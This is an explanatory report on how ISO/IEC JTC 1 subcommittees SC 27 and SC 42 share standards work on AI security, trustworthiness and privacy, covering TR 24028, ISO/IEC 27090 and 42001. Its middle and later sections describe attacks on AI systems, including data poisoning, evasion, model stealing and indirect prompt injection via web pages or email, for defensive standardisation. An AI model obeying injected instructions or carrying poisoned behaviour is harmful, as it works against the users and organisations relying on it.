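# How ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 and SC 42 divide the work on AI security, trustworthiness and privacy

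## The two subcommittees and the liaison between them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write their information technology standards in a joint technical committee, JTC 1. Two of its subcommittees deal with the security of artificial intelligence (AI). SC 27 covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection, and SC 42 covers AI. Neither has authority over the other. Both have projects on how AI systems can be attacked, leak personal data or fail to earn trust. They divide this work partly under JTC 1's general rules and partly under an arrangement dating from 2019, which SC 42 calls an "enhanced liaison".

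### How JTC 1 makes a standard

The members of JTC 1 are national standards bodies, such as ANSI for the United States and DIN for Germany. A country joins as either a voting participating member (P-member) or an observer. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 47 P-members, more than 4,500 experts and 24 subcommittees. Countries join each subcommittee separately, so SC 27 and SC 42 have different sets of voting members. SC 42 had 49 P-members in September 2025, and SC 27 has 55 in 2026.

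A subcommittee owns its projects. Its working groups, which are standing groups of experts, draft the documents and recommend what to do next, but the subcommittee makes the decision and national bodies vote on it. For example, in April 2024 SC 42 registered a preliminary work item (a topic under exploration, not yet an approved project) on removing identifying details from training data, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Six months later the working group returned with a full proposal, and SC 42 sent it to a twelve-week ballot of national bodies, over an objection from the United States and with Brazil abstaining, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). A technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, can start more easily. At the same plenary, SC 42 added one on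 data profiles to its programme by simple resolution, over an objection from France.

A committee in liaison cannot take part in these votes. It can read and comment on another committee's drafts, but it has to persuade that committee to accept its suggestions. Countries that belong to both subcommittees, such as the United States, can also influence the drafts by voting in each.

### Why the scopes cross

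SC 27 dates from 1990 and is best known for ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security in an organisation. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) describes the subcommittee's mission as writing generic standards that bodies in telecoms, finance, health care and transport use as the basis for their own. It lists AI security as one of the subcommittee's fields, alongside cloud computing, smart cities and biometrics. SC 27 therefore covers security, along with privacy, in any technology that needs it.

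SC 42 covers one technology, AI, in all its properties. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. Its formal scope is to be the "focus and proponent" of JTC 1's programme on AI and to give guidance to other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. JTC 1 set it up as a "system integration entity", a committee meant to coordinate work across several others as well as write its own standards.

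Almost any security problem in machine learning falls within both committees' scopes. Suppose an attacker slips corrupted records into the data on which a company trains a model. For a security committee, this is an attack that calls for controls on who can alter the data. For an AI committee, it is also a question of data quality and of how robust the model is to bad inputs. Both readings are valid, and the scopes contain no test for choosing between them. SC 42's duty to guide other committees does not settle the matter either, because whether a security standard for AI counts as an "AI application" is open to interpretation. SC 27 also helps other committees, including SC 42, with the security and privacy aspects of their subjects.

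Six working groups handle most of the contact between SC 27 and SC 42. In SC 27, WG 3 (security evaluation, testing and specification) writes the criteria laboratories use to assess products. WG 4 (security controls and services) is responsible for the project on attacks against AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, and WG 5 (identity management and privacy technologies) for the companion project on privacy, ISO/IEC 27091. In SC 42, WG 1 (foundational standards) maintains the common vocabulary and the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001, WG 2 deals with data, and WG 3 (trustworthiness) produced the overview report TR 24028.

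Trustworthiness work also takes place outside SC 42. SC 27 has an advisory group on the subject, and in 2019 JTC 1 created its own working group, WG 13, to guide trustworthiness work across all the subcommittees.

### From a study on privacy to an "enhanced liaison"

ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Standing Document on Liaisons* (2018) requires subgroups in related fields to establish and maintain liaisons. Each subgroup appoints representatives, who take part in the other's drafting but keep to their own committee's positions. They also help prepare formal statements and bring back relevant documents.

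SC 42's dealings with SC 27 soon went beyond this minimum. The first cooperation recorded in the published summaries of SC 42's plenary meetings (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024) dates from April 2019, when SC 27 was running a study called "AI impact on privacy". At its meeting in Dublin, SC 42 asked its trustworthiness group to review the study and send comments through the liaison representative by 15 June. In October 2019, in Tokyo, SC 42 set up an ad hoc group "to collaborate with" SC 27. Ad hoc groups are temporary and lapse unless the subcommittee re-establishes them.

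SC 42's ad hoc group for collaborating with SC 27 seems to have lapsed quickly. The summaries of the two 2020 plenaries do not mention it, and in December 2020 ISO's page on SC 42 listed an ad hoc group for liaison with SC 38, the cloud computing subcommittee, but none for SC 27. SC 42 re-established the group at its plenary of April and May 2021, still to collaborate with SC 27. In October 2021, April 2022 and October 2022, the group's task was described as "to respond to" SC 27, and by October 2022 it was numbered AHG 4. In April 2023, in Berlin, SC 42 re-established AHG 4, this time "for supporting the enhanced liaison" with SC 27.

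"Respond" implies that SC 27 had sent something, but the summaries never identify it. By contrast, when SC 42 formed a group in April 2019 to respond to SC 38, the summary named the document at issue, an amendment to ISO/IEC 19944. The three consecutive renewals could mean one long exchange or several short ones. Connecting them to the 2019 privacy study, the only item of SC 27's work named in the summaries, would be a guess.

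The enhanced liaison has continued since the meeting that named it. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists "Security, cybersecurity and privacy protection for AI" as the subject of the work with SC 27 and gives its status as an ongoing enhanced liaison. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) repeats the entry unchanged. In June 2026, ISO still listed the two subcommittees as in liaison with each other, each with access to the other's documents.

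It is less clear whether AHG 4 still exists. SC 42's resolutions of October 2024 renew a joint advisory group on sustainability and give instructions to another ad hoc group, AHG 7, but do not mention AHG 4. The 2025 plan mentions groups that SC 42 has set up for work with SC 27, along with one for SC 38, but describes them all as "temporary or long-term", so it is unclear which of them still meet. Its table of SC 42's structure omits ad hoc groups. The liaison was still active in 2026, but the last firm date for AHG 4, the group behind it, is April 2023.

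In a slide on security and privacy in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, Filip (2024) wrote that SC 42's trustworthiness group was "following AHG 3, PWIs and NPs in SC 27" (preliminary work items and new project proposals). AHG 3 could be a slip for AHG 4, but it more likely refers to SC 27's own AHG 3. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024* (2024) record thanks to that group's convenor, François Lorek, who had also been a support officer for WG 4, the home of SC 27's AI security project. On this reading, "in SC 27" applies to all three items in Filip's list. The resolutions do not give the remit of SC 27's AHG 3, so this reading is only probable.

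Much of the practical connection probably depends on individuals, because an editor who works in both subcommittees knows what each is drafting well before any formal statement arrives. At the same October 2024 plenary, SC 27 appointed Rusne Juozapaitiene of Lithuania as its liaison representative to SC 42. It also reappointed Milan Patel of the United Kingdom as editor of ISO/IEC 27090, and in the same week SC 42 reappointed Patel to edit an amendment to ISO/IEC 23053, its framework for machine learning systems. Srinivas Poosarla of India, SC 42's nominee to edit the project on de-identifying training data, was then an editor or co-editor of several privacy projects in SC 27/WG 5.

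### Where the arrangement sits among the modes of cooperation

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, the procedural rule book for both organisations, grade cooperation between committees in five modes:

- Mode 1: one committee does the work and keeps the other informed.
- Mode 2: one committee leads, and the other may send written contributions.
- Mode 3: one committee leads but hands a defined part of the work to the other, which has the specialists for it.
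- Mode 4: one committee leads, and the other sends delegates to its meetings who may speak but not vote.
- Mode 5: the two committees draft together, as equals, in a joint working group.

The modes exist mainly for relations between ISO and IEC committees, but people inside JTC 1 also use the mode numbers. In its 2025 plan, JTC 1 describes "enhanced liaison", which is not one of the five modes, as one of the new approaches to cooperation it has pursued. It gives its work with ISO/TC 307, the ISO committee for blockchain, as an example but does not define the term.

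The best clue to what "enhanced liaison" means is again in the trustworthiness group's report. Filip was planning a document on the governance of human oversight, which also concerns SC 40, the IT governance subcommittee. The report proposes to do the work "in enhanced liaison or mode 5" with SC 40, and another slide gives the choice as "enhanced liaison or JWG?" An enhanced liaison is thus a looser alternative to a joint working group. With an ad hoc group to prepare SC 42's side of the exchange, it most resembles modes 2 and 4, where one committee drafts the document and the other has an organised way to give its views.

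Both subcommittees have used the closer form with other partners.

| Subcommittee | Partner | Subject of the joint working group | Documents assigned by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | SC 40 (IT governance) | Governance implications of AI; disbanded April 2022 | ISO/IEC 38507, published |
| SC 42 | SC 7 (software engineering) | Testing of AI-based systems | 29119-11, 17847 |
| SC 42 | ISO/TC 215 (health informatics) | AI-enabled health informatics | 18988, 22989-2 |
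| SC 42 | IEC SC 65A (system aspects) | Functional safety and AI | 22440 (three parts), 25223 |
| SC 42 | ISO/TC 37 (language and terminology) | Natural language processing | 23281, 23282 |
| SC 42 | CASCO (ISO's conformity assessment committee) | Conformity assessment schemes for AI | 25336, later 42007 |
| SC 42 | ISO/TC 68 (financial services) | AI financial systems | none listed |
| SC 27 | ISO/TC 307 (blockchain) | Security, privacy and identity for blockchain | none listed |
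| SC 27 | SC 37 (biometrics) | Cybersecurity testing and evaluation of biometrics | 19989-1 |

SC 42 now has six active joint working groups and five ordinary ones, and presents this in the 2025 plan as a sign of how much it values collaboration. According to the plan, SC 42 administers all six joint groups, although ISO lists the health group under ISO/TC 215. SC 27's list of groups used to be longer. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2022) included a joint group on the cybersecurity of connected vehicles, which the subcommittee's 2026 page still mentions in its text but not in its list of current groups.

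Neither SC 27 nor SC 42 lists a joint group with the other, and none of these documents gives a reason. In contrast, SC 27 has a joint group with the biometrics subcommittee. The October 2024 resolution that formed it set out a title, an existing project and a possible second one. It also gave SC 27 the administrative lead, provided for a co-convenor from each subcommittee, and opened membership to the P-members of both. The enhanced liaison between SC 27 and SC 42 has no published equivalent of these terms. When SC 27 drafts a standard on AI security, SC 42 experts can comment through the liaison, but SC 27 controls the text and the vote.

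Outside bodies that want to reach the people working on AI security in JTC 1 therefore write to both subcommittees. Study Group 17, the security group of the International Telecommunication Union's standards arm (ITU-T), does this regularly. ITU's *LS on the progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2025), a statement on AI security strategy approved in December 2025, went to SC 27's WG 4 and WG 5 and to SC 42's WG 3, among other recipients. The most recent statement, ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026), is dated 30 July 2026. It concerns AI agents, is addressed to both subcommittees, and invites them to a new focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents.

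### Who decides when two subcommittees claim the same project

JTC 1, the parent of both subcommittees, makes the decision. It creates subcommittees and sets their scopes, which the management boards of ISO and IEC must ratify. Under the Directives, a national body that objects to a subcommittee's decision can appeal to the parent committee, and then to the management boards.

In April 2024, SC 42 considered an SC 7 proposal, then before JTC 1, for a new standard on testing machine learning systems, ISO/IEC 29119-16. SC 42 resolved that the proposal had "significant overlap" with a document already under way in the joint group of SC 42 and SC 7. It preferred that the project not go ahead and that SC 7 contribute anything missing to the existing document. If JTC 1 approved the project anyway, SC 42 wanted it placed in the joint group, and was content for SC 7 to maintain the standard after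 publication. SC 42 could not block the proposal itself, but gave these positions to its chair and committee manager as guidance for the discussion in JTC 1.

Subcommittees can also transfer work much more easily. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 approved assigning ISO/IEC 10267, a project on measuring personal information in data, to its privacy group. The project had until then belonged to SC 32, the data management subcommittee.

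The same resolutions show how little a subcommittee can do when JTC 1 wants to reassign work. JTC 1 was considering a new subcommittee for consumer privacy, which would have had a say in which existing privacy projects it took over. SC 27 objected that subcommittee chairs had been excluded from the group preparing the plan, and that moving projects would separate the work from the experts who understood it. It asked its chair to recommend that JTC 1 reconsider, though the United States and New Zealand voted against making that request. By June 2026, ISO's list of SC 42's liaison partners included an SC 44, for "consumer protection in the field of privacy by design", which suggests that JTC 1 went ahead with the plan in some form.

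No comparable dispute between SC 27 and SC 42 is on record. Neither subcommittee objected to the other's projects in the resolutions they passed in October 2024, when SC 27's projects on AI security and AI privacy were already well advanced.

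## Security and privacy in SC 42's trustworthiness report, ISO/IEC TR 24028

SC 42 described attacks on AI systems in ISO/IEC TR 24028, its technical report on trustworthiness in AI, before it had any special arrangement with SC 27.

### From project to publication

SC 42 approved the TR 24028 project in October 2018 in Sunnyvale, California, at the same plenary that created its trustworthiness group, WG 3. ISO/IEC JTC 1 names Orit Levin of the United States as editor and lists two related projects, on bias and on the robustness of neural networks. SC 42 submitted the draft for ballot at its Dublin plenary in April 2019, and ISO and IEC published it in May 2020 as *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence*.

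WG 3 had therefore drafted most of the security content before SC 42 set up its ad hoc group for working with SC 27 that October, although ballot comments could still have changed it.

No later edition has replaced the report. In June 2026, ISO/IEC listed the first edition as published (stage 60.60) and showed no confirmation or revision. BSI, the British standards body, listed the ISO/IEC report as current in July 2026. The Bureau of Indian Standards reissued the text unchanged as *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

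### The attacks it names

TR 24028 starts with threats common to any IT system, such as software bugs and data breaches, and adds three that are specific to machine learning. It credits these three to a 2018 report by Luxembourg's financial regulator, not to any SC 27 document.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from so that the trained model gives the results the attacker wants. A spammer might open hundreds of email accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam" until the filter learns to let them through. The danger is greatest for models that, like this filter, keep learning from new data.

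An adversarial input is one that an attacker has changed slightly, often in a way people cannot notice, so that a sound model misclassifies it. The report's example is a slightly modified traffic sign that confuses a self-driving car. The report describes an arms race in which new attacks often defeat a published defence within weeks. It is less convincing when it offers the reassurance that these attacks rely on close knowledge of a network's internal structure, which is usually hidden. Its own bibliography includes a 2018 paper by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge on reliable attacks against "black-box" models, whose internals the attacker cannot see.

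In model stealing, an attacker sends a model a very large number of queries, records the answers and trains a second model on them. This copies the model without a break-in. A rival lender could do this to a credit-scoring service by submitting thousands of invented applications and recording each score.

A further subclause deals with attacks on the hardware and low-level software that run the model. Malware on a shared cloud server might read a company's model out of memory, or change the order in which a program executes so that training goes wrong. The report also warns of future attacks on accelerators (the specialised chips used for machine learning), including the use of fake devices that pass for genuine ones. Many of these threats apply to any sensitive application.

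The list now looks short beside the one in *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute that identifies eleven major types of attack on predictive and generative AI. Such counts depend on how finely one divides the attacks, but TR 24028 omits prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will process.

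### Privacy threats, stage by stage

Collecting data for machine learning threatens privacy because the need for large, varied datasets conflicts with the principle of data minimisation, which is to collect only what the purpose requires. Storing the data creates another threat, because an intruder who gains access can expose everyone whose records are there.

During processing and modelling, machine learning can infer sensitive facts from harmless ones, such as an illness from a shopping history. It can also combine several sources to re-identify people in data stripped of names.

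Queries to a deployed model can extract information about individuals, so model stealing is also a privacy attack. Authorized users can do this as easily as intruders, so access controls alone will not prevent it. The report also covers uses of personal data that people never agreed to, such as profiling that affects their access to social services or credit cards.

### The remedies on offer

The mitigation clause has separate headings for transparency, explainability, controllability, bias, privacy, reliability, hardware faults and functional safety, but none for security. Remedies for the security threats are scattered through other clauses, and the report gives no remedy for some of them.

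| Threat | Remedy in TR 24028 |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Filtering anomalous records out of the training data |
| Adversarial inputs | No lasting defence; general advice on training with large, noisy datasets and on checking that classifications stay consistent |
| Model stealing | None |
| Attacks on hardware | Trusted execution environments; checks that accelerators are genuine |
| Excessive collection of data | Data minimisation, with a warning that it is hard to achieve |
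| Re-identification | k-anonymity, differential privacy, data-usage agreements |
| Extraction of personal data by query | None specific; metrics for comparing privacy techniques |

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that protects code and data even when malware controls the rest of the machine. It can keep a stored model secret, but it does not stop model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model using only its ordinary outputs.

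Under k-anonymity, each person's record matches at least k − 1 others on the attributes that could identify them. With k = 5, any combination of age and postcode in the data fits at least five people. Differential privacy adds random noise so the result of an analysis barely depends on any one person's data. The report cites research showing that k-anonymity can be insufficient, and suggests agreements with data recipients to manage the remaining risk.

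### Security among the other concerns

TR 24028 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Security and privacy are two of the twelve characteristics it gives as examples, along with safety, transparency and usability. The clause on vulnerabilities covers both alongside bias, unpredictability and "opaqueness" (the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its results), followed by poor specifications, software defects and human misuse. Security takes up about a page and a half of the 43-page document, compared with more than three pages for explainability.

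This grouping makes sense because a biased training set and a poisoned one can both produce a model that gives wrong answers, and the report traces both problems to the model's dependence on data. But the grouping hides one difference, which is that an attacker will adapt to the defence.

ISO/IEC TR 24028 takes its definition of security from ISO/IEC 25010, a software quality standard, rather than from SC 27. The definition concerns whether people and systems have only the access to data that their authorisation allows. That covers the theft of a database, but not a spammer who labels their own messages as harmless or a person who alters a traffic sign, because neither needs any access beyond what they already have.

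Five SC 27 documents appear in a bibliography of more than 130 entries:

- ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for information security management, which supplies definitions of integrity, reliability and vulnerability
- ISO/IEC 21827, on security engineering, the basis for the definition of an asset
- ISO/IEC 29100, the privacy framework, for data minimisation
- ISO/IEC 20889, on techniques for de-identifying data
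- ISO/IEC 27040, on storage security

None of these is about AI. The bibliography omits the SC 27 standards that matter most to auditors and test laboratories: ISO/IEC 27001, its catalogue of controls (ISO/IEC 27002), and the product evaluation criteria in ISO/IEC 15408.

WG 3 departed from SC 27's usage on one point. The report calls the ISO/IEC 27000 definition of an asset "insufficient" because it assumes that only organisations own things of value, and extends the term to individuals and groups. Under the wider definition, a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects has something at stake, even if the employer loses nothing. There is no sign that SC 27 objected to the change.

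### What a technical report can and cannot do

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements, so an auditor can ask a company for evidence that it meets each one and withhold a certificate if the evidence is missing. TR 24028 has no comparable requirements for an auditor to check. It has no normative references, meaning other standards that a user must apply, and its scope excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness. Its advice on data poisoning is that proper filtering "can help", but it doesn't specify how much filtering is enough, who should do it or what records to keep.

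The adoption of TR 24028 as an Indian Standard does not change this, because the Bureau of Indian Standards kept the wording. A buyer could require a supplier by contract to take account of the report, but neither side could easily prove compliance or breach.

The report can still give people common terms and help "the standards community" find gaps in AI standards, which is one of its stated goals. Its conclusions identify a large gap, because quantifiable measures of quality that could support trust in AI "are yet to be established". This is a problem for the report's definition of trustworthiness, which depends on verification. The report leaves the requirements to later documents.

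### What WG 3 did next

Most of WG 3's later work addresses one characteristic at a time. In October 2024 Filip, its convenor, listed ten published documents, nine projects under way and six preliminary work items. Their topics include robustness (the ISO/IEC 24029 series), bias, explainability, transparency, controllability and human oversight, as well as risk management and functional safety. Neither security nor privacy appears in any of the titles.

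Filip's explanation is the line on a slide saying that WG 3 was "following" work in SC 27 on security and privacy. The slide is about a matrix that WG 3 was building to show which characteristics its documents covered. It lists safety in general and the robustness of AI systems other than neural networks as outstanding. It does not list security or privacy, although WG 3 had no project on either. WG 3 seems to have counted on SC 27 to cover both.

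SC 27 was producing work that fits this reading. In April 2024 its WG 3, which handles security evaluation, asked to register a preliminary item on evaluating AI-based technology (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, 2024). An SC 27 technical report, listed in Britain as BSI's *Security and privacy in artificial intelligence use cases*, gives best practices for assessing security and privacy in such cases, particularly those SC 42 had collected in TR 24030. SC 27's *ISO/IEC 27090*, published in 2026, gives guidance on data poisoning and model theft, two of the three threats on TR 24028's list.

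Even so, the evidence supports a working practice, not a formal handover. A formal handover would require JTC 1 to change a subcommittee's scope, or one subcommittee to give up a project and another to accept it, as happened when SC 27 took over a project from SC 32 in October 2024. No such handover is on record for AI security, and a working group convenor cannot make one by presenting a slide.

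SC 42 has also kept part of the subject. It still owns TR 24028 and could revise the security clause. In the same month as Filip's report, it sent its proposal on de-identifying training data to ballot. Adversarial inputs also raise questions of robustness, which remains a WG 3 topic. The slide shows at most that WG 3 had no security or privacy projects of its own in October 2024, and WG 3 could have started some since.

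### Other groups with a claim on trustworthiness

SC 42/WG 3 is responsible for AI trustworthiness and drafts standards. SC 27 has an advisory group, AG-2, titled "Trustworthiness", but the title doesn't mention AI. The ISO/IEC JTC 1 page on SC 27 names the group's convenor, Ricardo Villalon Fonseca of Costa Rica, but gives no terms of reference. As an advisory group, AG-2 presumably advises SC 27 and leaves the drafting to the working groups. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *SD11* (2022), an overview of the subcommittee's work, already listed trustworthiness among its "latest developments".

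JTC 1's own group, WG 13, has a wider remit. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, its tasks are to complete the terminology and to maintain an inventory, with a "heat map", of trustworthiness work in JTC 1, other ISO and IEC committees and outside bodies. JTC 1 says this is partly to avoid duplication, although an inventory can only show where two subcommittees overlap, not resolve the overlap.

ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC1 WG 13 Business Plan 2021* (2022) lists liaison representatives from four subcommittees, including SC 27 but not SC 42. The omission is surprising because the group's job is to map the field. There may have been an informal link through Ireland's national body, which is one of sixteen listed in the plan and provides the convenor and secretary of SC 42/WG 3.

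In July 2022 JTC 1 published a nine-page vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), under its own name rather than a subcommittee's. Its characteristics of trustworthiness include all twelve from TR 24028, plus accuracy, controllability and robustness. Security and privacy are on both lists, so any group responsible for trustworthiness can claim an interest in them, while SC 27's own scope covers them directly. WG 13 has since been drafting a broader document on trustworthiness concepts, ISO/IEC 31303. It had reached a second working draft by March 2025, when an ITU study group sent comments in ITU-T's *LS/o/r on comments on ISO/IEC 2nd WD 31303* (2025).

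## SC 27's standard on attacks against AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090

SC 27 published ISO/IEC 27090, its guide to attacks on AI systems, in October 2026, more than six years after SC 42's TR 24028. It covers more attacks than the earlier report and gives more advice on detecting and limiting each one. It applies to any organization that develops or uses AI systems. Like TR 24028, it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

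### From first draft to publication

WG 4, SC 27's group for security controls, started the project in 2022. An ISO/IEC standard normally goes through three drafts. The subcommittee's members comment on the committee draft. National bodies across ISO and IEC then comment and vote on the draft standard, and later approve or reject the final draft without changing its technical content.

ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of 27090 on 21 March 2024. BSI opened the next version, the draft standard, to British comment on 16 April 2025 (*Draft ISO/IEC 27090*, 2025), and Germany accepted comments until 9 July (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC registered the final draft on 12 March 2026 and published the standard on 14 October (ISO/IEC, 2026).

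### What the standard contains

IsecT, a security consultancy, outlines the published standard under the title *ISO/IEC 27090*. Clause 5 is about applying information security to AI systems, and clause 6 sets out the types of compromise. Clause 7 covers mitigations and how they interact with the threats and with one another. These interactions matter because one measure can affect several attacks. For example, a limit on queries per user hinders someone copying a model and also slows someone searching for an input that fools it.

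Annex A maps attacks to stages of the AI life cycle and to the assets at risk. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. Annex C deals with federated learning, in which several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data.

The standard covers at least a dozen attacks. It gives each about a page, which describes the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. The table below lists the main attacks. Its last two columns follow *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (van der Veer, 2024), a set of slides by an expert who worked on 27090. He sorted attacks by stage and asset while the standard was still in draft, and Annex A may place some of them differently.

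| Attack | What the attacker does | When | What it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampers with the training data | Development | Model behaviour |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model itself, or a pre-trained component used to build it | Development or operation | Model behaviour |
| Evasion | Designs an input that makes a sound model err | Operation | Model behaviour |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Operation | Secrecy of training data |
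| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data, or features of it, from the model's outputs | Operation | Secrecy of training data |
| Model stealing | Copies the model, by querying it or by breaking in | Development or operation | Intellectual property |
| Prompt injection | Puts instructions into text that a language model reads | Operation | Model behaviour |
| Output injection | Gets the model to produce output that attacks another system | Operation | Any connected system |

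Membership inference can do harm even when the attacker learns only that someone's record was in the training data. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, that fact reveals the person's diagnosis. Model inversion extracts more information and might recover a recognisable face from a face recognition system.

Prompt injection can be direct, when the user types the hostile instructions, or indirect, when the instructions are in a web page or email that the model reads for the user. An output injection attack might make a chatbot's answer include code that runs in the reader's browser.

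The boundary between evasion and poisoning is not always clear. IsecT's summary describes evasion as using crafted "training or prompt inputs", which would overlap with poisoning. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, separates the two by defining poisoning as manipulating the training dataset or pre-trained components, and evasion as using inputs designed to make the model err.

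### What it takes from SC 42

ISO/IEC 27090 draws on four documents from SC 42's programme, one of which SC 42 wrote jointly with the IT governance subcommittee. It uses ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 5338 for the consequences of an attack at different points in a system's life. It uses ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 38507, which concern management and governance, for detection and mitigation.

ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary standard, defines the basic concepts of AI and the roles of those involved, such as providers and customers, and gives a generic model of the AI life cycle. ISO/IEC 5338 describes the processes for each stage by adapting ISO/IEC 12207, the standard for the software life cycle. The stages are inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. Design and development includes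 a process for AI data engineering, where most data poisoning would happen. This process includes collecting and labelling data and tracing its origin.

Annex A needs stages of this kind. If SC 27 had defined its own, a company would have had to match the stages in its security guidance to those in its development process. Van der Veer was also the lead author of 5338, so at least one person knew both documents in detail.

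Outside material came from OWASP as well as SC 42. OWASP is a non-profit organization for software security, and van der Veer founded its AI project in 2022. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* puts its contribution to 27090 at 70 pages, made through an official liaison. It is not clear how much of this material remains in the published text.

IsecT does not say whether SC 27 made any of the four SC 42 documents a normative reference. Because 27090 only gives guidance, such a reference would affect how readers interpret its terms more than what a company has to do.

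### What SC 42 takes from SC 27

SC 42 refers to SC 27's standards more loosely. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) reproduces SC 42's management system standard unchanged, and its only normative reference is ISO/IEC 22989. A company can therefore conform to 42001 without applying any SC 27 standard.

SC 42 copied the definition of information security in ISO/IEC 42001, "preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information", from the 2018 edition of SC 27's ISO/IEC 27000. SC 27 has since replaced that edition; ANSI now sells a 2026 edition. Unlike the access-based definition in TR 24028, the copied definition covers poisoning by someone who had permission to supply the data. A note in 42001 also refers readers to SC 27's privacy framework, ISO/IEC 29100, for roles in handling personal data.

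The guidance in 42001 names data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion as threats to consider when documenting a design, but doesn't explain how to counter them. ISO/IEC 27090, published almost three years later, explains some of this.

42001 shares its clause structure with ISO/IEC 27001, which covers general security, so a company can run both management systems together. ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, a catalogue entry for 42001, lists 27001 among the standards suitable for this. SC 42's risk guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, does not require 27001 either. Its identical European edition, CEN/CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), has three normative references: ISO 31000 on risk management, the risk vocabulary in ISO Guide 73, and 22989.

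### From "failures" to "compromises"

The title of 27090 changed three times during drafting, and the scope changed with it.

| Version | Title, after "Cybersecurity — Artificial Intelligence" | Subject in the scope |
|---|---|---|
| In use until early 2025 | Guidance for addressing security threats and failures in artificial intelligence systems | "security threats and failures" |
| Draft standard, April 2025 | Guidance for addressing security threats to artificial intelligence systems | "security threats and failures" |
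| Final draft, March 2026 | Guidance for addressing security threats and compromises to artificial intelligence systems | "security threats and compromises specific to" AI systems |
| Published, October 2026 | Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems | Unchanged |

ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Artificial Intelligence* still had the first title in January 2025. The draft standard dropped "failures" from its title but kept the word in its scope, according to ISO/IEC (2025). By September 2025, soon after the comment period closed, "compromises" had replaced "failures" in both places, so national comments may have prompted the change. The words "Guidance for" were gone by the June 2026 edition of the final draft, according to ISO/IEC (2026). The German title in that entry still includes "Fehlern" (errors or failures), probably because nobody had updated the translation.

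None of these entries gives a reason for replacing "failures". SC 27 may have wanted to exclude unintentional failures, but the word probably never covered them. In its 2025 page on the drafts, *ISO/IEC 27090*, IsecT complained that the original proposal and the drafts concentrated on deliberate attacks. It also found "security failures" unclear and asked whether it meant vulnerabilities, incidents or "compromises maybe". On this evidence, the new word made the scope clearer without removing much from the text. Adding "specific to" does seem to narrow the scope, since it excludes threats that affect any computer system.

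SC 42's ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with some non-malicious failures. It covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning whether they keep performing well as conditions change. For example, a test might check that a slightly blurred photograph still gets the same label. Part 1 gives an overview of ways to assess robustness, and part 2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. The testing guidance in 42001 refers readers to part 1.

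The two scopes suggest that SC 27 may have been willing to leave accidental failures to this series, but no committee source confirms this. The series would cover only some of those failures. It is limited to neural networks, and SC 42's work on other AI systems was still unfinished in October 2024. Robustness testing is also not designed to find a labelling mistake that a company has made throughout its data.

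### An example: poisoned training data

Suppose an insurer trains a neural network to flag fraudulent claims, using past claims bought from a data supplier. A fraud ring breaks into the supplier's system and relabels its own past claims as honest. The model learns to approve similar claims, and the insurer notices only when its losses rise.

TR 24028 would help the insurer recognise the attack, and its main advice is to filter anomalous records out of the training data. Filtering may not work here, because the claims look normal and only the labels are wrong.

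The entry on poisoning in ISO/IEC 27090 covers the possible consequences and the ways to detect and limit the attack, and Annex A relates the attack to a life cycle stage and an asset. Van der Veer's slides suggest what the advice may include. They describe how poisoned data can arrive through the supply chain as well as by direct tampering, and their countermeasures include managing data suppliers, checking data quality, using training methods that resist poisoning, and having people oversee the model's decisions.

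The insurer could use the methods in the 24029 series to test whether small changes to a claim alter the result. The poisoned model might well pass, because it approves the ring's claims consistently. Accuracy figures would also be misleading if the test claims came from the same supplier.

ISO/IEC 42001 would help most with the investigation. Its guidance recommends recording where data came from, when it last changed and how it was labelled, and it suggests rules on approved suppliers. With those records, the insurer could find every model it trained on the supplier's data. Unlike the other three documents, 42001 also sets requirements that an auditor can check. The insurer must assess its AI risks, justify any listed control it leaves out, and consider the guidance on the rest. An auditor could therefore ask whether the insurer had considered poisoning, but 42001 sets no minimum level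 of protection for the insurer's filtering.

The documents overlap mostly in identifying the threat, since TR 24028, 27090 and 42001 all name data poisoning. They give less guidance on recovery, such as whether to retrain the model or return to an earlier version, and when it is safe to use again. ISO/IEC 42001 has a general clause on correcting failures, and 27090 may cover some of this under mitigation, but the entries in 27090 have no separate part on recovery.

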